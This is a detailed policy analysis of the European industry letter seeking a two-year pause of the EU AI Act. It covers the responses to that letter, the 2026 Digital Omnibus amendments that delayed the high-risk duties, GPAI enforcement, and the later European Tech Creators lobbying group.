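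The founders' main worry was the cost to small companies. Julia Elf, Schildt's partner in a new venture, said that bigger companies would "probably be fine" because they could afford lawyers and compliance staff, while start-ups might leave Europe or lose investors. If she is right, Airbus and BNP Paribas needed a delay less than the founders did, and the EU could have helped the founders with a narrower exemption for small companies. The two groups overlapped slightly. Quinn names TomTom, the Dutch navigation company, as one of the founders' supporters, and TomTom's chief executive is also on the initiative's list.

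### The Commission's answer

The Commission replied within a day. "Let me be as clear as possible, there is no stop the clock," Regnier told reporters on 4 July. He also ruled out a grace period or a pause, explaining that the deadlines were set in law.

This answer sounded firmer than it was. Regnier was describing the law as it stood, which the Commission could not suspend by itself, and he did not promise that the Commission would never propose changing it. Virkkunen had left that possibility open in June, and another spokesperson had said that "all options remain open" for the digital simplification package due at the end of the year. Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* qualified its headline with "at this stage". In November the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties.

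The signatories soon lost their best argument about GPAI. Regnier said the Code would be ready in time, according to heise online's *AI Act*, and the Commission published it on 10 July, a week after the letter.

### The counter-letter

In an open letter on 9 July, 43 organisations and nine individual experts urged the Commission not to delay or reopen the Act (full text in the 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act*, 2025). Four groups drafted it, including the consumer organisation BEUC and the digital rights network EDRi, according to ECNL's *Open letter against attempts to delay or reopen the AI Act* (2025). The signatories included Amnesty International and Open Future, the think tank whose researchers Warso and Keseru have criticised the €150 billion pledge.

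The groups were responding to the general pressure for a clock-stop and did not name the executives' letter. They saw no credible evidence that a delay was necessary, and asked for an impact assessment and a public consultation before any change. They also objected that the Commission had still not set up the advisory forum that gives civil society a formal voice under the Act. Their other objection was that the Commission had recently withdrawn a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI.

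Their sharpest charge was that industry was taking advantage of a delay in the standards for which companies were "mainly responsible". This is possible, because companies take part in the committees that write the standards, but the groups gave little evidence in their letter. The presentation to governments attributed the delay to technical difficulty, the search for consensus and an influx of experts who had never drafted a standard. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the standards bodies agreed to give six of the most delayed drafts to a small group of experienced experts. This evidence fits an overloaded committee at least as well as deliberate obstruction. Even if some large technology companies did slow the work down, it would be hard to blame signatories such as the retailer Carrefour.

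### How good was the case for two years?

The signatories were right that the duties for high-risk systems would apply before the standards were ready. The duties were due in August 2026, and the standards bodies were aiming to finish at the end of that year. A company that started preparing in time for August would have had to guess what the standards would require, and perhaps redo the work later. Zenner, who runs the office of the German MEP Axel Voss, told Andrews that Voss and others had warned during the negotiations on the Act that its deadlines were too short.

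But late standards don't account for a two-year delay. If the standards arrived in December 2026 and companies had a year to apply them, the duties could start in December 2027, 16 months late instead of 24. The Polish note and Virkkunen both tied a postponement to missing standards. The executives instead asked for a fixed period and included GPAI models, whose Code was only weeks away.

The evidence of wider confusion is weaker. Mukherjee and Foo cite an Amazon Web Services survey in which more than two thirds of European businesses struggled to understand their responsibilities under the Act. The company sells cloud computing and AI and had its own interest in lighter rules. The finding is believable, but it is as much a reason for better guidance as for a delay.

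But the pause would have delayed the Act's rules on data quality and human oversight by two years, leaving people with less protection if a faulty system rejected them for a job or a loan. Other laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination, would still have applied. The Irish MEP Michael McNamara thought a delay acceptable, but warned that a long one could deprive the law of "the momentum it needs to work".

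A delay also rewards companies that have done nothing to prepare, because they save the money that their competitors have already spent on staff, documentation and testing. In June Virkkunen said that talk of a delay had already made companies less willing to take part in the process. A pause would also have prolonged the uncertainty that the executives complained about. But Eduardo Ustaran, a lawyer at Hogan Lovells, told Andrews that a pause could help everyone, as long as companies kept working towards compliance.

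The opponents' strongest argument was that a pause could lead to wider changes, because once a bill to amend the AI Act is before Parliament, members can try to change much more than its dates. They thought the EU's first simplification package, which began as an effort to reduce paperwork, had ended up gutting the rules on corporate sustainability. The signatories' stated aims supported this fear, since they wanted the pause to make room for changes to the Act and other digital laws. Busch had refused to sign because he thought a pause alone was too little.

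## What the law gave the signatories, from July 2025 to December 2026

A year later, the signatories got part of what they had asked for. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems by 16 months for Annex III uses, such as hiring, and by 12 months for Annex I products, such as medical devices. The duties for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models had started on time in August 2025, and the EU left them in place.

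### Mistral and the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice that the Commission published on 10 July 2025 has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Mistral, the letter's signatory with the most at stake in the GPAI rules, adopted the Code that summer, as did OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but Meta refused. Most of the letter's other signatories had no models that the Code could apply to.

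Within weeks of asking for a delay until August 2027, Mistral volunteered to follow the Code, which gives detailed instructions for the same duties. Mistral could want a delay and still follow the Code, because the duties were going to apply from 2 August 2025 anyway and following it was the easiest way to show compliance.

The Code still offers a company less legal protection than a technical standard would. *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament's research service, explains that the Commission presents the Code as a practical tool comparable to standards, but following it doesn't create the same presumption of compliance. By October 2026 the Commission had not yet asked anyone to write standards for GPAI models.

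### How the delay became law

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, the first amendment to the AI Act. It was part of a wider package of changes to digital law, as the law firm White & Case notes in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

The Commission's proposal tied the new starting dates to the missing standards. Once the Commission decided that enough standards or other guidance were available, the duties would start six months later for Annex III systems and twelve months later for Annex I products. Without such a decision, they would start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I products.

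Parliament and the Council dropped the link to standards and turned these two backstops into fixed dates. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) refers to legal certainty and avoiding further delays in its recitals, the numbered paragraphs that set out the reasons for the law, but doesn't explain this change. The likely reason is that, with that link, a company selling hiring software might have had only six months' notice of its deadline. Fixed dates remove that problem but bring back an older one, because the duties will start in December 2027 even if the standards aren't ready.

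The European Parliament adopted its first amendments on 26 March 2026. Negotiators were expected to finish in late April, but a disagreement over Annex I delayed them, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. They reached a provisional deal on 7 May. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as it announced in *AI Act: EP approves simplification measures and “nudifier” app ban*. The Council approved it on 29 June. The EU published the law on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties for Annex III systems would have started.

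Marcelin reports that the first standard for high-risk systems, on quality management for AI providers, came out in October 2026 and that the rest were still in development. Under the old timetable, the duties would have started two months earlier, before companies had any standard to follow.

### Request and result

| Duties | Original start | Start requested in the letter | Start under the amended law | Delay |
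|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems, Annex III | August 2026 | August 2028 | 2 December 2027 | 16 of the 24 months requested |
| High-risk products, Annex I | August 2027 | no separate date | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
| GPAI models | August 2025 | August 2027 | unchanged | none |

In their letter, the executives proposed August 2028 as the new date for high-risk AI systems in general, and the law set that date for Annex I products. They got what they asked for if they meant the date to include products, but only one of the two years if they wanted two years added to the original deadline.

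The benefit also varies between signatories. Personio gains 16 months for any high-risk hiring software, and Philips gains 12 months for medical devices that contain high-risk AI. Airbus and Mercedes-Benz gain less, because most of the AI Act does not apply directly to products covered by the laws in Section B of Annex I, which include aircraft and cars. Both companies may still use high-risk systems elsewhere, for example in recruitment.

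Some systems can avoid the new requirements for much longer than the 16-month delay. The Act already had a grace period for systems on the market before the duties start, and the amendment clarifies how it works. A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a type and model before then can keep selling that model without meeting the requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A supplier that launches a hiring tool for private employers in November 2027 could sell it for years under this rule. Software companies change their products often, so manufacturers of physical devices may benefit more.

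### Changes to the duties themselves

The signatories had also wanted simpler rules, and they got several modest changes. The broadest concerns AI literacy. Since February 2025, the Act had required companies that provide or use AI to ensure that their staff understood it well enough. Companies now have to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, which is easier to prove. The EU also extended some of the concessions for small companies to firms with up to 750 employees.

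Machine builders got a larger change. The EU moved its machinery law to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so most of the Act no longer applies to machinery directly. The Commission still has to write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. Parliament and the Council also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so an AI function that only makes a product more convenient or efficient can no longer make that product high-risk.

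General Catalyst had complained in its launch report about 27 national compliance schemes. The amendment addresses a small part of this complaint. When a company builds an AI system on its own GPAI model, the Commission's AI Office now supervises that system, with exceptions for fields such as policing and finance. Mistral's chatbot should therefore have one main supervisor instead of many. A company like Personio, which sells a specialised product, still deals mainly with national authorities. Hugo Weber of Mirakl had complained about the term "substantial modification", but the law firm Cooley lists no new definition of it among the changes.

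Parliament and the Council also rejected some of the relief the Commission had proposed. The Commission wanted to exempt providers from registering a system whose use is listed in Annex III if they judge that it is not high-risk. Parliament and the Council kept the requirement but shortened the registration form.

They made the Act stricter in one respect. Since 2 December 2026 it has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material and "nudifier" apps, which generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The European Commission lists this as the Act's ninth prohibited practice. The ban also covers general image generators if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material with them and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. It may therefore affect signatories such as Black Forest Labs and Photoroom, though a company with good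 filters should be at little risk of breaching it.

A four-month grace period for labelling AI-generated content ended the same day. Providers of generative systems that were on the market before August 2026 now have to mark their output so that software can recognise it. Providers of newer systems had to do this from the start.

### Enforcement of the GPAI duties since August 2026

The request to delay the GPAI duties was refused, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

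Under the letter's timetable, providers would have had no such duties in December 2026. Mistral could have released a new model without publishing a summary of its training data. OpenAI and Google, whose models are more powerful, would not have had to assess systemic risks or report serious incidents to the Commission. The delay would have relieved Mistral's American competitors at least as much as Mistral.

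The pause could also have hurt some of the other signatories. A retailer like Carrefour that builds on someone else's language model would have waited another two years for a legal right to technical information about it. It might have accepted the delay in order to get new models sooner, but the executives did not discuss this trade-off in their letter.

The refusal changed little for older models. Providers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, the same date the signatories wanted for all models. But developers replace their models so quickly that this later deadline probably covers few of the leading ones in use at the end of 2026.

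### Less protection, or only more time?

The civil society groups that opposed a delay in July 2025 feared it would leave people unprotected and open the Act to wider changes. Both happened to some extent. The Act's requirements for hiring systems will not protect applicants before December 2027, and the grace period may delay that protection well beyond then. Lawmakers also used the occasion to soften the literacy duty and rearrange the rules for machinery.

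The groups' worst fears did not come true, though. The risk categories and most of the duties remain, and the nudifier ban is a new protection. The weaker literacy duty is a loss, but a smaller one than the 16 months without rules for AI in hiring or credit scoring.

Other critics think the EU changed too little. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, that the amendments are "more cosmetic than real", and that the EU only gave itself more time. Roland Busch of Siemens had made a similar point a year earlier when he explained why he would not sign the letter.

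Raposo is right that a company with a high-risk system under Annex III will face nearly the same requirements in December 2027 as it would have faced in August 2026. Whether that is a failure depends on what was wrong with the Act. If the main problem was that companies had no standards to follow, the delay is a sensible remedy, provided the standards bodies use the time to write them. The delay does not help a company that finds the requirements themselves too heavy. Raposo's criticism is weaker for machinery, because the EU changed which rules apply to it.

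### How much did the letter matter?

Parliament and the Council justify the delay in the recitals by citing the late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. They also mention consultations with stakeholders, but not the initiative or its letter. The omission is weak evidence against the initiative's influence, since legislators rarely credit lobbyists in the text of a law.

Governments and business groups were already discussing a pause in the AI Act before the executives sent their letter. The Commission published its proposal the day after Macron and Merz attended the initiative's meeting with investors in Berlin, but it must have written most of such a long legal text before the meeting.

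The content of the law also suggests that the letter was not its source. The executives had asked for a fixed two-year pause, whereas the Commission linked its dates to the standards, as in the proposal that Poland had passed on. The final dates are fixed, but they come from the Commission's backstops. The law gave the executives nothing on general-purpose AI.

National governments had more direct power over the result because they vote in the Council. Germany had been pushing for lighter rules independently of the companies, according to The Next Web's *Europe’s biggest tech CEOs have formed a standing lobby group*. A dispute over Annex I, which the executives had not mentioned, delayed the deal in April. The eventual change for machinery suits a large German industry and probably Siemens, whose chief executive had declined to sign.

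The letter probably helped a little. It showed that well-known European companies wanted a delay, which made it harder to dismiss the idea as an American demand, and it gave sympathetic ministers something to cite. But the EU would very likely have postponed the high-risk duties even without the letter, because no standards would be available in August 2026.

### The European Tech Creators

By spring 2026 some of the signatories' companies had more direct access to the Commission. The chief executives of Airbus, ASML, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens had formed the European Tech Creators, a group that is in permanent dialogue with von der Leyen. At least three of these companies, Airbus, ASML and Mistral, had backed the July 2025 letter.

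European Tech Creators' manifesto, *Europe's Tech Creators' Wake-Up Call*, is broader than the letter and doesn't ask for a delay or mention the AI Act by name. The seven want digital rules that work as "agile guardrails", easier mergers, more private capital and a permanent forum with political leaders. Together their companies have annual revenues of €417 billion and more than 957,000 employees.

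The Next Web points out that the group met von der Leyen in late April and that the EU's institutions began moving towards a deal on the Omnibus within a week. The meeting probably made little difference to the delay, because Parliament had already voted on its amendments in March and negotiators had expected to finish in April. The chief executives may have added some pressure to settle the remaining dispute.

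Their access to the Commission is a more serious concern. Von der Leyen appointed Siemens chairman Jim Hagemann Snabe as the EU's unpaid special envoy for industrial AI. Centre-left members of Parliament and watchdog groups objected that the Commission was too close to companies it regulates. The Commission does not consider his position at Siemens a conflict of interest. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, defended the appointment as an offer of help from industry.

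### The Paris summit in December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the Tech Creators met European leaders in Paris, at a summit hosted by Macron alongside a meeting of the French and Dutch governments. BMW had joined the original seven companies. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* describes plans for computing capacity from Mistral and ASML, chip design centres involving BMW, Siemens, Airbus and ASML, and AI models for designing and testing vehicles. Another 80 companies presented about 30 projects worth more than €3 billion in total.

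The French presidency estimated that the eight companies' projects could add up to €150 billion a year to European GDP by 2030–2035. The initiative's pledge was also €150 billion, but that was for investment, and the two figures have no known connection. *European AI initiative aims to narrow the technology gap* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the companies had not yet settled how to fund the projects.

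Neither account of the summit mentions the EU AI Champions Initiative. The Government of the Netherlands' *Franco-Dutch tech dialogue* (2026), a joint declaration from September that names the Tech Creators as a partner, does not mention it either. Kitson writes that the companies have coordinated their efforts since February 2025, the month General Catalyst launched the initiative. He may have confused the two groups, since The Next Web treats the Tech Creators as a new organisation in 2026.

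The two groups have members in common. Airbus, ASML, Mistral, SAP and Siemens were among the initiative's launch supporters. A Federation of German Industries speaker profile of zu Fürstenberg puts the initiative's membership at more than 140 companies, compared with about 110 on its own website. Some members may have been among the 80 companies with projects in Paris. But there is no sign that the initiative helped to organise the summit, and its largest supporters no longer need General Catalyst to arrange a meeting with von der Leyen.
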